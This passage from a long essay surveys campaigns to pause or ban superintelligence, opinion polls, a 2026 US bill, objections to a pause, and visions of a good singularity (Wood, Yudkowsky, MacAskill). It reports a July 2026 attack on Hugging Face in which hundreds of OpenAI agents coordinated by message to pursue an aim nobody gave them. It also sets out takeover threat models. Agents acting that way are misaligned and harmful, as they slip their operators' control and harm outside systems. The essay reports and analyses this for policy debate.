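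Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took that case to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system does well in training, rather than by writing goals into a program, and that many different goals could produce the same good performance. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, though people now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost none. A superintelligence might satisfy the goals it acquired in training in equally unexpected ways, and it would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live. Developers could not learn by trial and error either, they add, because nobody would survive the first serious error.

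Critics such as the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, reply that developers have far more control over training than evolution had over people, and can study many weaker systems first. They add that slightly wrong goals need not be deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a system too weak to take over cannot show how it would behave if it could. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports them on one point, because training had left OpenAI's agents pursuing an aim that nobody had given them. It does not show that such aims would survive every attempt to correct them, so the book's title expresses more certainty than the evidence justifies.

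Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with something like today's methods and understanding, although their title sounds like an argument against ever building one. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people with enhanced intelligence will one day solve the problem that MIRI failed to solve. In 2000 Yudkowsky dismissed uploading because he thought it would come too late to matter, but a long halt would give such slower routes time to arrive. He still wants a positive singularity, but no longer believes that his generation can produce one by building AI.

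### From a six-month pause to a ban

The table compares MIRI's main allies and some campaigners who want much less than MIRI does.

| Campaign | Demand | Condition for resuming | Supporters | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable | Over 30,000 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | No laboratory paused in response |
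| PauseAI, since 2023 | A treaty to pause the most powerful general AI | Proof of safety and democratic control | Volunteer groups in several countries | Protests and letters from legislators, but no treaty |
| ControlAI, since 2023 | A ban on superintelligence and binding rules for the most powerful AI | Its 2024 plan envisaged 20 years to build safeguards | Over 100 British parliamentarians by December 2025 | No British ban |
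| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Over 50,000 signatories within weeks | A bill in Congress with a stricter ban |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | The same prohibition, with off-switches, liability and limits on corporate power | Scientific consensus and democratic consent | Political, labour and religious groups | No law |
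| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | American support for international tools to slow AI | None, because it asks for no pause | 1,324 employees of AI companies | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators and a slower, coordinated pace | Safety work keeps up with capabilities | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis | Some evaluators and short delays, but no law |

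The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the 2023 letter a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused to pause. It gave laboratories no way to check that their rivals had stopped. Amodei wrote three years later that a pause then would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act for themselves. He compared studying them to learn about later dangers to studying human psychology with "experiments on bacteria". This is a fair objection to pausing for research, but governments could still have used the time to prepare laws and inspections, which take years to arrange and do not depend on having a dangerous model to study.

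In October 2025 the institute went much further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full one-sentence statement. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported over 1,000 experts and public figures as signatories at the launch, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The total had passed 50,000 by the time of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

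The ban could end only with both scientific agreement and public support. The second condition resembles Häggström's demand for the consent of a majority of humanity. Neither condition has a numerical threshold or a designated judge, and this vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. MIRI could read the statement as a call for a long delay before superintelligence, while a religious leader could read it as a call for a permanent ban.

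PauseAI and ControlAI campaign continuously for similar demands. PauseAI was founded by Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, and its volunteers demonstrate outside AI companies. PauseAI also organised a letter in August 2025 in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise. ControlAI, based in London, mainly briefs legislators one at a time. Anyone can count the supporters it gains this way, but a British parliamentarian who endorses a ban in principle has not voted for one and cannot bind the American companies that lead the field.

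The Pro-Human AI Declaration widened the coalition further. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* describes it as an open letter advocating "pro-human values and control over AI development". The Declaration covers extinction, monopolies, children, personal liberty and work. This breadth attracts people who will never worry about runaway AI, but it also lets politicians satisfy part of the coalition by passing a law on chatbots without addressing superintelligence.

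### Employees and executives ask for brakes

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and called it the most important open letter in years. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

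*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so. People who disagree about whether slowing down is already necessary can therefore sign the same letter. The request is still useful, because a government that waits for an emergency to work out how to inspect a data centre will be too late.

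Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do better to race, whatever its rivals did. Several executives claim they would rather slow down if the others do, and race only if they don't. If they mean it, they need a way to check on one another more than they need punishments. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a joint pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

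*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each company let outside evaluators check its work with the same sort of access as its employees, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wanted to act now because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

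Governments were less enthusiastic. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to curb China's development. Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's supply of advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such restrictions protect the American lead while the United States slows down, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the slowdown is for everyone's safety.

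On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei set out principles for a law and called pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". His main new proposal was a speed limit on self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next one, except in safety work. Anthropic began testing a 14-day wait.

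A waiting period puts time between the rounds of improvement in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, without making each round smaller. If each new generation has to wait 90 days, there can be at most about four generations a year, however fast the machines work. With a 14-day wait, there could be 26. The limit hardly affects a company that needs six months per model, and it matters most if the loop becomes very fast. A company could try to avoid the limit by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a much more capable model, so whether the law worked would depend on how it defined such a model.

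Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. This is more than any company did in response to the 2023 letter. But the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, the month it first sold shares to the public. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it then paused further frontier releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

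Mowshowitz supported most of Amodei's proposals but doubted that the companies had kept their promise about evaluators. He wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators had not received the full access an employee has, because the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. He also asked whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei objects only to an unfair pause or to any pause. Amodei has said he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. MIRI already believes they cannot, and this disagreement about safety matters more than anything in their policy proposals.

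### What the public wants

Opinion polls seem to favour the campaigners. The figures below come from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), YouGov (2026), AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

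| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | 2,123 US adults | Whether companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" | 77% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | US adults | Support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
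| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | Americans | Whether AI is advancing too fast or too slowly | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

The wording affects what these answers mean. The Axios Harris statement combines slowness with getting things right, which few people would oppose. The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group, and its question describes a pause that leads to safety without mentioning any drawbacks. People who think AI is moving too fast may also want it to go only slightly slower. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Fox News, which surveyed 1,001 registered voters, likewise summarised their view as "go slow".

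The results from Pew and AP-NORC are almost the same, although the summer's attacks came between the two polls. This is only weak evidence that the attacks did not change opinion, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent. Poll results differ on age. Baby boomers were the most cautious group in the Axios Harris poll, at 91 per cent, while AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The polls appear to be solid evidence of broad support for a slower pace, but not of finer patterns such as differences by age.

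Support for a slowdown has so far put little pressure on politicians, because people can express it in a poll without giving anything up. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and economic growth. Respondents could rate all of these as important, but voters have to choose between candidates who differ on all of them at once.

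Suppose, with invented numbers, that 64 per cent of voters want slower AI but only one in 50 of them would change their vote over it. A candidate who opposed a slowdown would lose about 1.3 per cent of the vote, and might win it back with advertising paid for by a technology company. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party handled AI better, so the issue gives them little help in choosing between the parties. Many also feel powerless. A truck driver in Minnesota, whose main fear was losing his job, told the pollsters' reporter that he could do nothing to control AI.

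Voters do act when AI affects their own neighbourhood, as the local ballots on data centres showed. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. They are possible allies for campaigners, but people who want a data centre built somewhere else do not necessarily want a worldwide halt to building superintelligence.

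### A ban in Congress

The demand for a ban reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause development of the most advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. That is about half of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Companies could not train or modify such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

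If a pause ends when a department has its full staff, an administration could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The permanent ban is hard to apply because it covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, and a company may not know whether a system fits that description until it has built it. The pause avoids this difficulty because it is defined by computing power, which inspectors can measure in advance.

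Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A week earlier, Sanders had spoken at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

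Sanders has a different aim from MIRI's. In a column for *The Atlantic*, summarised in Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), he blamed the drive to superintelligence on transhumanism, the belief that technology should carry people beyond human nature. He quoted Altman's 2017 prediction that humanity would be the first species to design its own descendants. Yudkowsky came from the same transhumanist circles, and MIRI's preferred future still includes people with enhanced minds. Sanders and MIRI can support the same halt, but they would become opponents if scientists declared superintelligence safe.

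By December 2026 neither version of the bill had left committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders planned to reintroduce it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. By then the Democrats had won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause and a ban to top their agenda on the first day. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto one that passed. His administration has ruled out compulsory licences for new models, so a law on testing, evaluators or incident reports looks more likely than a ban before 2029.

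### Objections to a pause

The most common objection is that a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead. Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If the American lead is nine months, a six-month pause by the United States alone would cut it to three months, and a one-year pause would put the country behind. This is a good argument against a long pause by one country. MIRI and PauseAI answer that they are asking for a treaty. Sanders's bill also calls for international agreements, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

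A treaty needs inspectors who can find cheaters. Large data centres are easy to see, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. If the amount they need falls to a third each year, after four years they need only about an eightieth, and some dangerous projects would fall below a limit that once covered them all. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose a very low limit of about eight of the best 2024 chips in one place without supervision, and would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. These rules would be harder to evade, but governments would be much less willing to accept them.

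A second danger is that computing power accumulates unused during a pause. Suppose the largest affordable training run grows fourfold each year. After a two-year pause, a laboratory could make its next run 16 times as large as its last, skipping intermediate models from which researchers might have learned. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised this objection, among others, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), and added that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Governments could reduce the jump by also limiting chip production, or by raising the permitted size in steps. If they doubled it every six months, laboratories would take two years to reach the larger size. A pause might also reduce the accumulation by itself, since investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them.

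Opponents also worry about who would control the restrictions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but hadn't discussed how to control the officials with power over it. He expected large companies to write the rules and shut out their competitors. Amodei would apply his law only to companies at the frontier, which would protect small firms until they became serious rivals. Advocates of a ban can add that an unrestrained race may also concentrate power, because the winner would own the most capable machine. This partly answers Le Pogam's objection, but supervising every cluster of more than eight chips would require an intrusive authority, which a bad government could use for other purposes.

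The last worry is that people might prolong a pause indefinitely. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, raised this in 2023 and argued that they would then miss out on the medicine and wealth AI could bring. The Statement on Superintelligence makes an endless pause plausible because it requires a scientific consensus before the ban is lifted, and a determined minority of scientists could always deny that there was one. A law could instead expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or name the tests that a safe system would have to pass. Campaigners who want an eventual singularity have the most reason to insist on such terms, but MIRI has put far more effort into getting a halt than into saying how it would end.

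All these arguments assume that superintelligence is a realistic prospect. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. If that is right, they think, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They prefer to make society better at withstanding accidents and attacks. Many ways of doing this, such as stronger computer security, would be worthwhile under either view. The disagreement matters for the drastic measures, and the speed at which AI took over AI research in 2026 makes it harder to plan on decades of gradual change.

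### Protest and the effective altruists

Effective altruists had mostly tried to influence AI by advising officials and working inside the companies. In September 2023 their online forum held a week of debate about a pause. Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's American branch, argued there that effective altruists had neglected the public. She said that people without technical training could understand the demand for a pause, and that many already agreed with it. She has since accused effective altruists of being too close to the AI companies to oppose them. The two groups are close, as Karnofsky's career shows, and other effective altruists work on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic.

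People who preferred to work quietly feared that protest would reduce a complicated subject to slogans, turn AI into a partisan issue and offend the researchers whose help they needed. A mass movement also cannot control who joins it. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat it linked to a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a group known for blocking the company's doors. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence.

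Evidence from the climate movement gives Elmore some support. Researchers surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022. They reported in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 that people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. A radical group may therefore help its milder allies even if most people dislike it. The result may not carry over to superintelligence, however, because the British public already knew a lot about climate change. Protest at least addresses the main problem that the polls reveal for campaigners, which is apathy rather than disagreement.

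Opponents say some of these campaigns only imitate a popular movement. In 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, described how small groups had tested which warnings about AI worked best on the public, and she traced much of the money behind the wider cause to a few rich donors. ControlAI sponsored a video on the popular YouTube channel SciShow in 2025. That year OpenAI also sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, in part to find out whether Musk was funding them. Some recipients said he was not and accused the company of intimidation.

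The charge fits some groups better than others. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI are professional organisations with large donors, and collecting signatures does not make them grassroots movements. PauseAI's local groups do depend on volunteers. But whoever paid for the campaigns, the independent polls found that most Americans were worried about the speed of AI, and the companies on the other side have far more money. Voters can fairly ask any of these groups who funds it and who decides what it demands. The answer to the second question is more revealing, because some members of the coalition want superintelligence later and others never want it.

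## David Wood's Singularity Principles and other descriptions of a good outcome

Campaigners for a positive singularity have to give people some idea of what "positive" means, whereas campaigners against superintelligence can work together without agreeing on what future they want to protect. David Wood, a futurist who calls himself a singularitarian, wrote the Singularity Principles, a list of rules for developing technology that he hopes people with different ideals can accept. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want. More recently, the philosopher William MacAskill has argued that people who worry about the long-term future think too much about survival and too little about how good life will be afterwards.

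### The Singularitarian Stance

Wood has chaired meetings of London Futurists, a discussion group, since 2008. He sets out his views, which he calls the Singularitarian Stance, on the website of Transpolitica, a political organisation he directs. He thinks AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would transform human life and would be very hard to control. He also thinks its outcome could be terrible or wonderful.

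People who are certain how the singularity will turn out have no reason to campaign. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, Wood criticises enthusiasts who consider a good singularity inevitable. Some of them believe, as Yudkowsky once did, that a supremely intelligent machine would also be supremely ethical. Wood adds that even if this were true of an ideal machine, the one that developers actually build might have faults, or a careless company might have disabled its ability to refuse harmful orders.

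Wood takes his definition of a good outcome from the science-fiction writer David Brin, whom he quotes in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. In Brin's positive singularity, ordinary people can share in spectacular advances and improve themselves dramatically, but nobody has to, and society keeps most of its core values of decency. In a negative singularity, technology also advances, but in ways that people of our generation would find unpalatable or loathsome. This definition excludes a future that some accelerationists would welcome, in which machines replace humanity. But its standard is the tastes of people now alive, who disagree with one another and may be wrong. For example, many Europeans in 1500 would have loathed a society that tolerated every religion.

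### Twenty-one principles

Wood introduced the Singularity Principles in the last chapter of *Vital Foresight*, a 642-page book published in 2021. A year later he devoted a short book to them, *The Singularity Principles*, published by Transpolitica. Wood's principles are rules for anyone who develops powerful technology, whereas Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 described what members of his movement believed. Wood says developers should know what they want to achieve, which methods would achieve it best and how they will deal with surprises.

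| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Goals and outcomes | Question desirability; count side effects on outsiders; get independent reviews; consult people from different backgrounds; study everything the technology will interact with; anticipate fat tails (extreme results that a bell curve would make very rare) |
| The technology itself | Reject opacity; promote resilience, verifiability and auditability; clarify risks to users; clarify trade-offs |
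| Responsible development | Hold developers to account; punish false claims about products; favour cooperation on safety; run tests in simulated environments; maintain human oversight |
| Evolution and enforcement | Seek wide agreement on the principles; supply resources to fill gaps; halt development when developers cannot follow the principles; write them into law |

**Question desirability.** Developers should write down the good outcomes they expect before they start, and consider more than one way of reaching them. In Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes*, Wood gives the example of people who want less extreme weather. They might decide to remove greenhouse gases from the atmosphere, become attached to that solution and take up risky geo-engineering. A singularity campaigner who followed this rule would have to ask whether the hoped-for cures and wealth require a superintelligence,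 as Wood does in Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*. He suggests the world might allow limited AI research and prevent AGI if lesser technologies turn out to be good enough, though nobody knows exactly which developments could lead to AGI.

**Anticipate fat tails.** Wood wants developers to ask whether society could survive a ruinous result, as well as whether it could cope with a bad one, because extreme results can be much more common than a bell curve predicts. If daily measurements follow a bell curve, a result six standard deviations from the average should occur less than once in a million years. In August 2007, however, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. The bell curve assumes many independent influences, but the investments were linked. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also shows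 the effect of such links. If each of OpenAI's 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of joining in, about 12 would have done so. But the agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined.

**Maintain human oversight.** AI may recommend the next steps in developing a product, but people should make every serious decision. In Transpolitica's *Responsible development*, Wood adds that several independent AIs should check the recommendations, and that people should practise deciding without AI so that they do not come to depend on it. Oversight protects people only while they can understand what they are approving, so it would fail in Yudkowsky's example of a DNA sequence that nobody can check.

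**Halt development.** Developers who cannot follow one of the principles, and cannot yet fix the problem, should stop until they can. In Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement*, Wood compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line could pull to stop the line after noticing a fault. Each stop reduced output, but the cars became more reliable. The comparison shows why a careful company might accept delays, but Toyota's customers rewarded it for better cars. An AI developer that stops because of a danger to the whole world bears the full loss from the delay and shares the benefit with everyone, including its rivals.

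The rule would also stop a lot of work. The first three groups contain 17 principles for individual projects. If a project had an independent 95 per cent chance of satisfying each, it would satisfy all 17 only about 42 per cent of the time. Developers could correct some failures more easily than others. Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics* tells readers to be wary of systems whose workings nobody understands, which include every large language model. "Wary" could mean anything from extra tests to a ban, so the effect of Wood's principles depends on who interprets them.

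### Who would apply them

In Transpolitica's *Growing a coalition of the willing*, Wood proposes a broad alliance of volunteers, professional bodies, parliaments and international organisations such as the European Union and the United Nations. Parliaments would write parts of the principles into law, and voters would remove politicians who broke their promises. He wants much of the skilled work to be publicly funded because, according to Transpolitica's *Key success factors*, experts on a company's payroll may not be independent enough. He also worries that an authority strong enough to enforce the principles might abuse its power, and relies on democratic supervision to prevent this.

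An alliance of the willing has little power over developers who don't want to join, so the plan depends on legislation. Wood cites American antitrust law as evidence that governments can restrain powerful companies. They can, but the Supreme Court did not break up Standard Oil until 1911, 21 years after Congress passed the Sherman Act. On the London Futurists podcast, Wood's co-host, Calum Chace, said he was partly unconvinced by the principles, and Wood agreed that the projects he recommended were hard.

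Wood wrote in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* that AGI was more likely to arrive by 2050 than by 2030, but that nobody could rule out the earlier date. He also expected the world to take a long time to adopt his principles, as it had with action on climate change. If AGI is on course to arrive by 2030 and adoption is that slow, the world will adopt them too late unless something delays AGI.

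### The case for singularity activism

In April 2023, a month after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, Wood argued for such a delay in a talk to London Futurists. Part of his summary appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *The case for Singularity Activism*, and *The AI summer keeps going* gives it in full. He listed five responses to the AI systems released that year:

1. "Yawn". People have exaggerated AI's importance before, are doing so again, and should attend to more tangible problems.
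2. "Full speed ahead with more capabilities". Developers should reach the benefits as soon as possible and avoid regulators who would stifle innovation.
3. "Accelerate sensible safety research". The risks are real, and the work on them needs more resources quickly.
4. "Pause huge AI experiments". Developers should stop training larger language models for at least six months while people work out better rules.
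5. "Enforce a halt on AI capabilities research". A six-month pause in some research is too little to prevent a probable catastrophe.

Wood favoured the fourth. He argued that AGI might be only three to five years away, between 2026 and 2028, and described four ways in which advanced AI could fail catastrophically. Like MIRI, he wanted to slow AI down because he hoped for a "wonderful, positive Singularity", but he asked for a much shorter delay.

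Six months was too short for parliaments to agree on the rules Wood wanted, but a pause would at least have shown that developers could stop. No laboratory paused. In April 2025, *Choose coordination not chaos* (Wood, 2025) called for "a growing wave of people worldwide" to campaign for coordinated governance of advanced AI. By November 2026 he was making memes, and *2026 in memes* (Wood, 2026) compared futurists to Cassandra, the prophetess nobody believed. He wanted them to be more like Archimedes and find a lever that could move the world. AI companies have since accepted some of what he asked for, such as outside reviewers and temporary halts, but there is no sign that they got these ideas from him.

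### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Wood remarks that philosophers, poets, theologians, politicians and engineers would disagree about what it means for a machine to treat people well. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed an approach that wouldn't require them to agree. He no longer trusted a superintelligence to discover the right goals by itself, so he wanted engineers to build an AI that would predict what humanity would choose under better conditions, and act on that prediction.

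He begins with a man who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. The man asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and wants to give the man what he is really after should hand him box B. Yudkowsky called this deeper wish the man's volition. For humanity as a whole, the AI would go through roughly these steps:

- Model what each person wants now.
- Predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together.
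- Find where these predicted wishes agree.
- Act where the agreement is strong, and require less agreement to rule something out than to do it.

Yudkowsky had two good reasons for this design. If programmers wrote their own values into a superintelligence, they might make their moral mistakes permanent, as the ancient Greeks might have done with slavery had they built one. People would also have less reason to fight over who built the machine if it would serve everyone regardless.

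One objection is that wishes may not converge. Suppose that everyone knows all the relevant facts and has to choose between a quiet life on Earth, expansion into space and merging with machines. A third rank the options in that order. Another third prefer expansion, then merging, then the quiet life, and the rest prefer merging, then the quiet life, then expansion. Two-thirds prefer the quiet life to expansion, two-thirds prefer expansion to merging, and two-thirds prefer merging to the quiet life. Whichever future the AI picks, a majority would rather have a different one, and more knowledge would not help because everyone already knows the relevant facts.

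Yudkowsky answered that the AI should act only where people's wishes agree. People might well agree on preventing extinction, but an AI that does little else may leave the larger choices to whoever builds the next AI.

The programmers would also have to choose the procedure, including whether to count children, the dead or animals, how much agreement is enough, and in what order the imagined people learn new facts. The order matters because a person may reach different conclusions depending on which argument comes first. If the programmers count only living humans, animals will do well only if better-informed humans would care about them. Each choice could change the result, so the method reduces the programmers' power over the outcome but doesn't remove it.

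The result would also be hard to check. If the AI concluded that a wiser humanity would want something appalling, people could not tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or made an error. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the outcome and veto it, without any power to change it. This would help protect against disaster, but it would let one person's present views decide whether the outcome went ahead. He later came to think that people should attempt the scheme only once they could reliably give an AI very complicated goals, and that the first powerful machines should do more limited jobs.

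*Time to think about ASI constitutions* proposes that people start drafting guiding principles for a superintelligence now, because one might follow AGI within months. People can read and argue about a written constitution beforehand, unlike a prediction of humanity's better wishes. But the people who draft it could write in the errors of their own time, which Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid.

### Surviving and flourishing

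In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) divides the value of the long-term future into two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids extinction or a permanent loss of control this century. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if humanity survives, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. He treats a failure to survive as worth roughly nothing, so the expected value of the future is Surviving multiplied by Flourishing.

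His example assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best, which gives an expected value of 8 per cent. Removing all risk would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the future without reducing the risk would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best would add as much expected value as removing all risk.

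The arithmetic is correct. If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* the value of the future given survival, the ratio of the two gains is

*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*)

which is more than 1 whenever *S* is larger than *F*. The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the last two apply his method to people with different views.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from removing the risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
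|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.44 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.47 |

People who think almost any future with humans in it would be nearly as good as possible should therefore work on survival, and so should people who expect AI to kill everyone. MIRI's leaders expect that to happen unless governments stop AI development.

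MacAskill's low figure for the value of the future comes from an argument he makes with Fin Moorhouse. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), they compare the best futures to a small island that a ship could easily miss. A society might get most things right and still mistreat digital minds or share out the resources of space badly. They suggest that such factors multiply. If there are ten and society achieves 80 per cent on each, the future is worth only about 11 per cent of the best. But if the factors add up, the same society scores 80 per cent, and with an 80 per cent chance of survival, failing to survive and falling short of the best future are equally large problems. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls moral views "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best on those views. The factor of 36 therefore depends on a disputed theory of value as well as on forecasts.

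MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection. Even if the problem of flourishing is 36 times as large as the problem of survival, a donor should prefer survival if the same money would solve more than 36 times as large a share of the survival problem. Suppose $10 million would remove 1 per cent of the risk of extinction. The same money, spent on flourishing, would do equal good if it closed about 0.03 per cent of the gap between the expected future and the best one. Nobody knows how to measure that, so MacAskill claims only that the two problems are of similar priority. Supporters reply that the field is so small that early work could achieve a lot. One of them joked in *The case for trying to make good futures better* that about twelve people were working on it.

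A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* called it dangerous to assume that surviving is always better than not surviving. Some futures might contain so much suffering that they are worse than extinction. Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of extinction and, if it survives, is equally likely to get a future worth 40 per cent of the best one or a future worth minus 20 per cent. Survival is then worth 10 per cent on average. Making the bad futures neutral would raise the expected value of the future by 8 percentage points, while removing all risk of extinction would raise it by 2. This supports MacAskill's view that survival is not enough, but it suggests campaigning against terrible futures before pursuing the best ones. MacAskill takes the risk of terrible futures seriously, but he suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority.

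Many people will also wonder why they should work hard to improve a future that is already wonderful. MacAskill accepts that a future with only 10 per cent of the value of the best possible future could be far better than today's world, and that duties to people alive now generally favour work on survival. His argument will mainly persuade people who care a great deal about value in the distant future.

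The series gives campaigners no reason to hurry. It recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, preventing a dictatorship after AGI and making early decisions temporary. A campaigner who wants the best possible singularity may therefore want a longer delay than one who only wants to survive it.

### Whether agreement on procedure is enough

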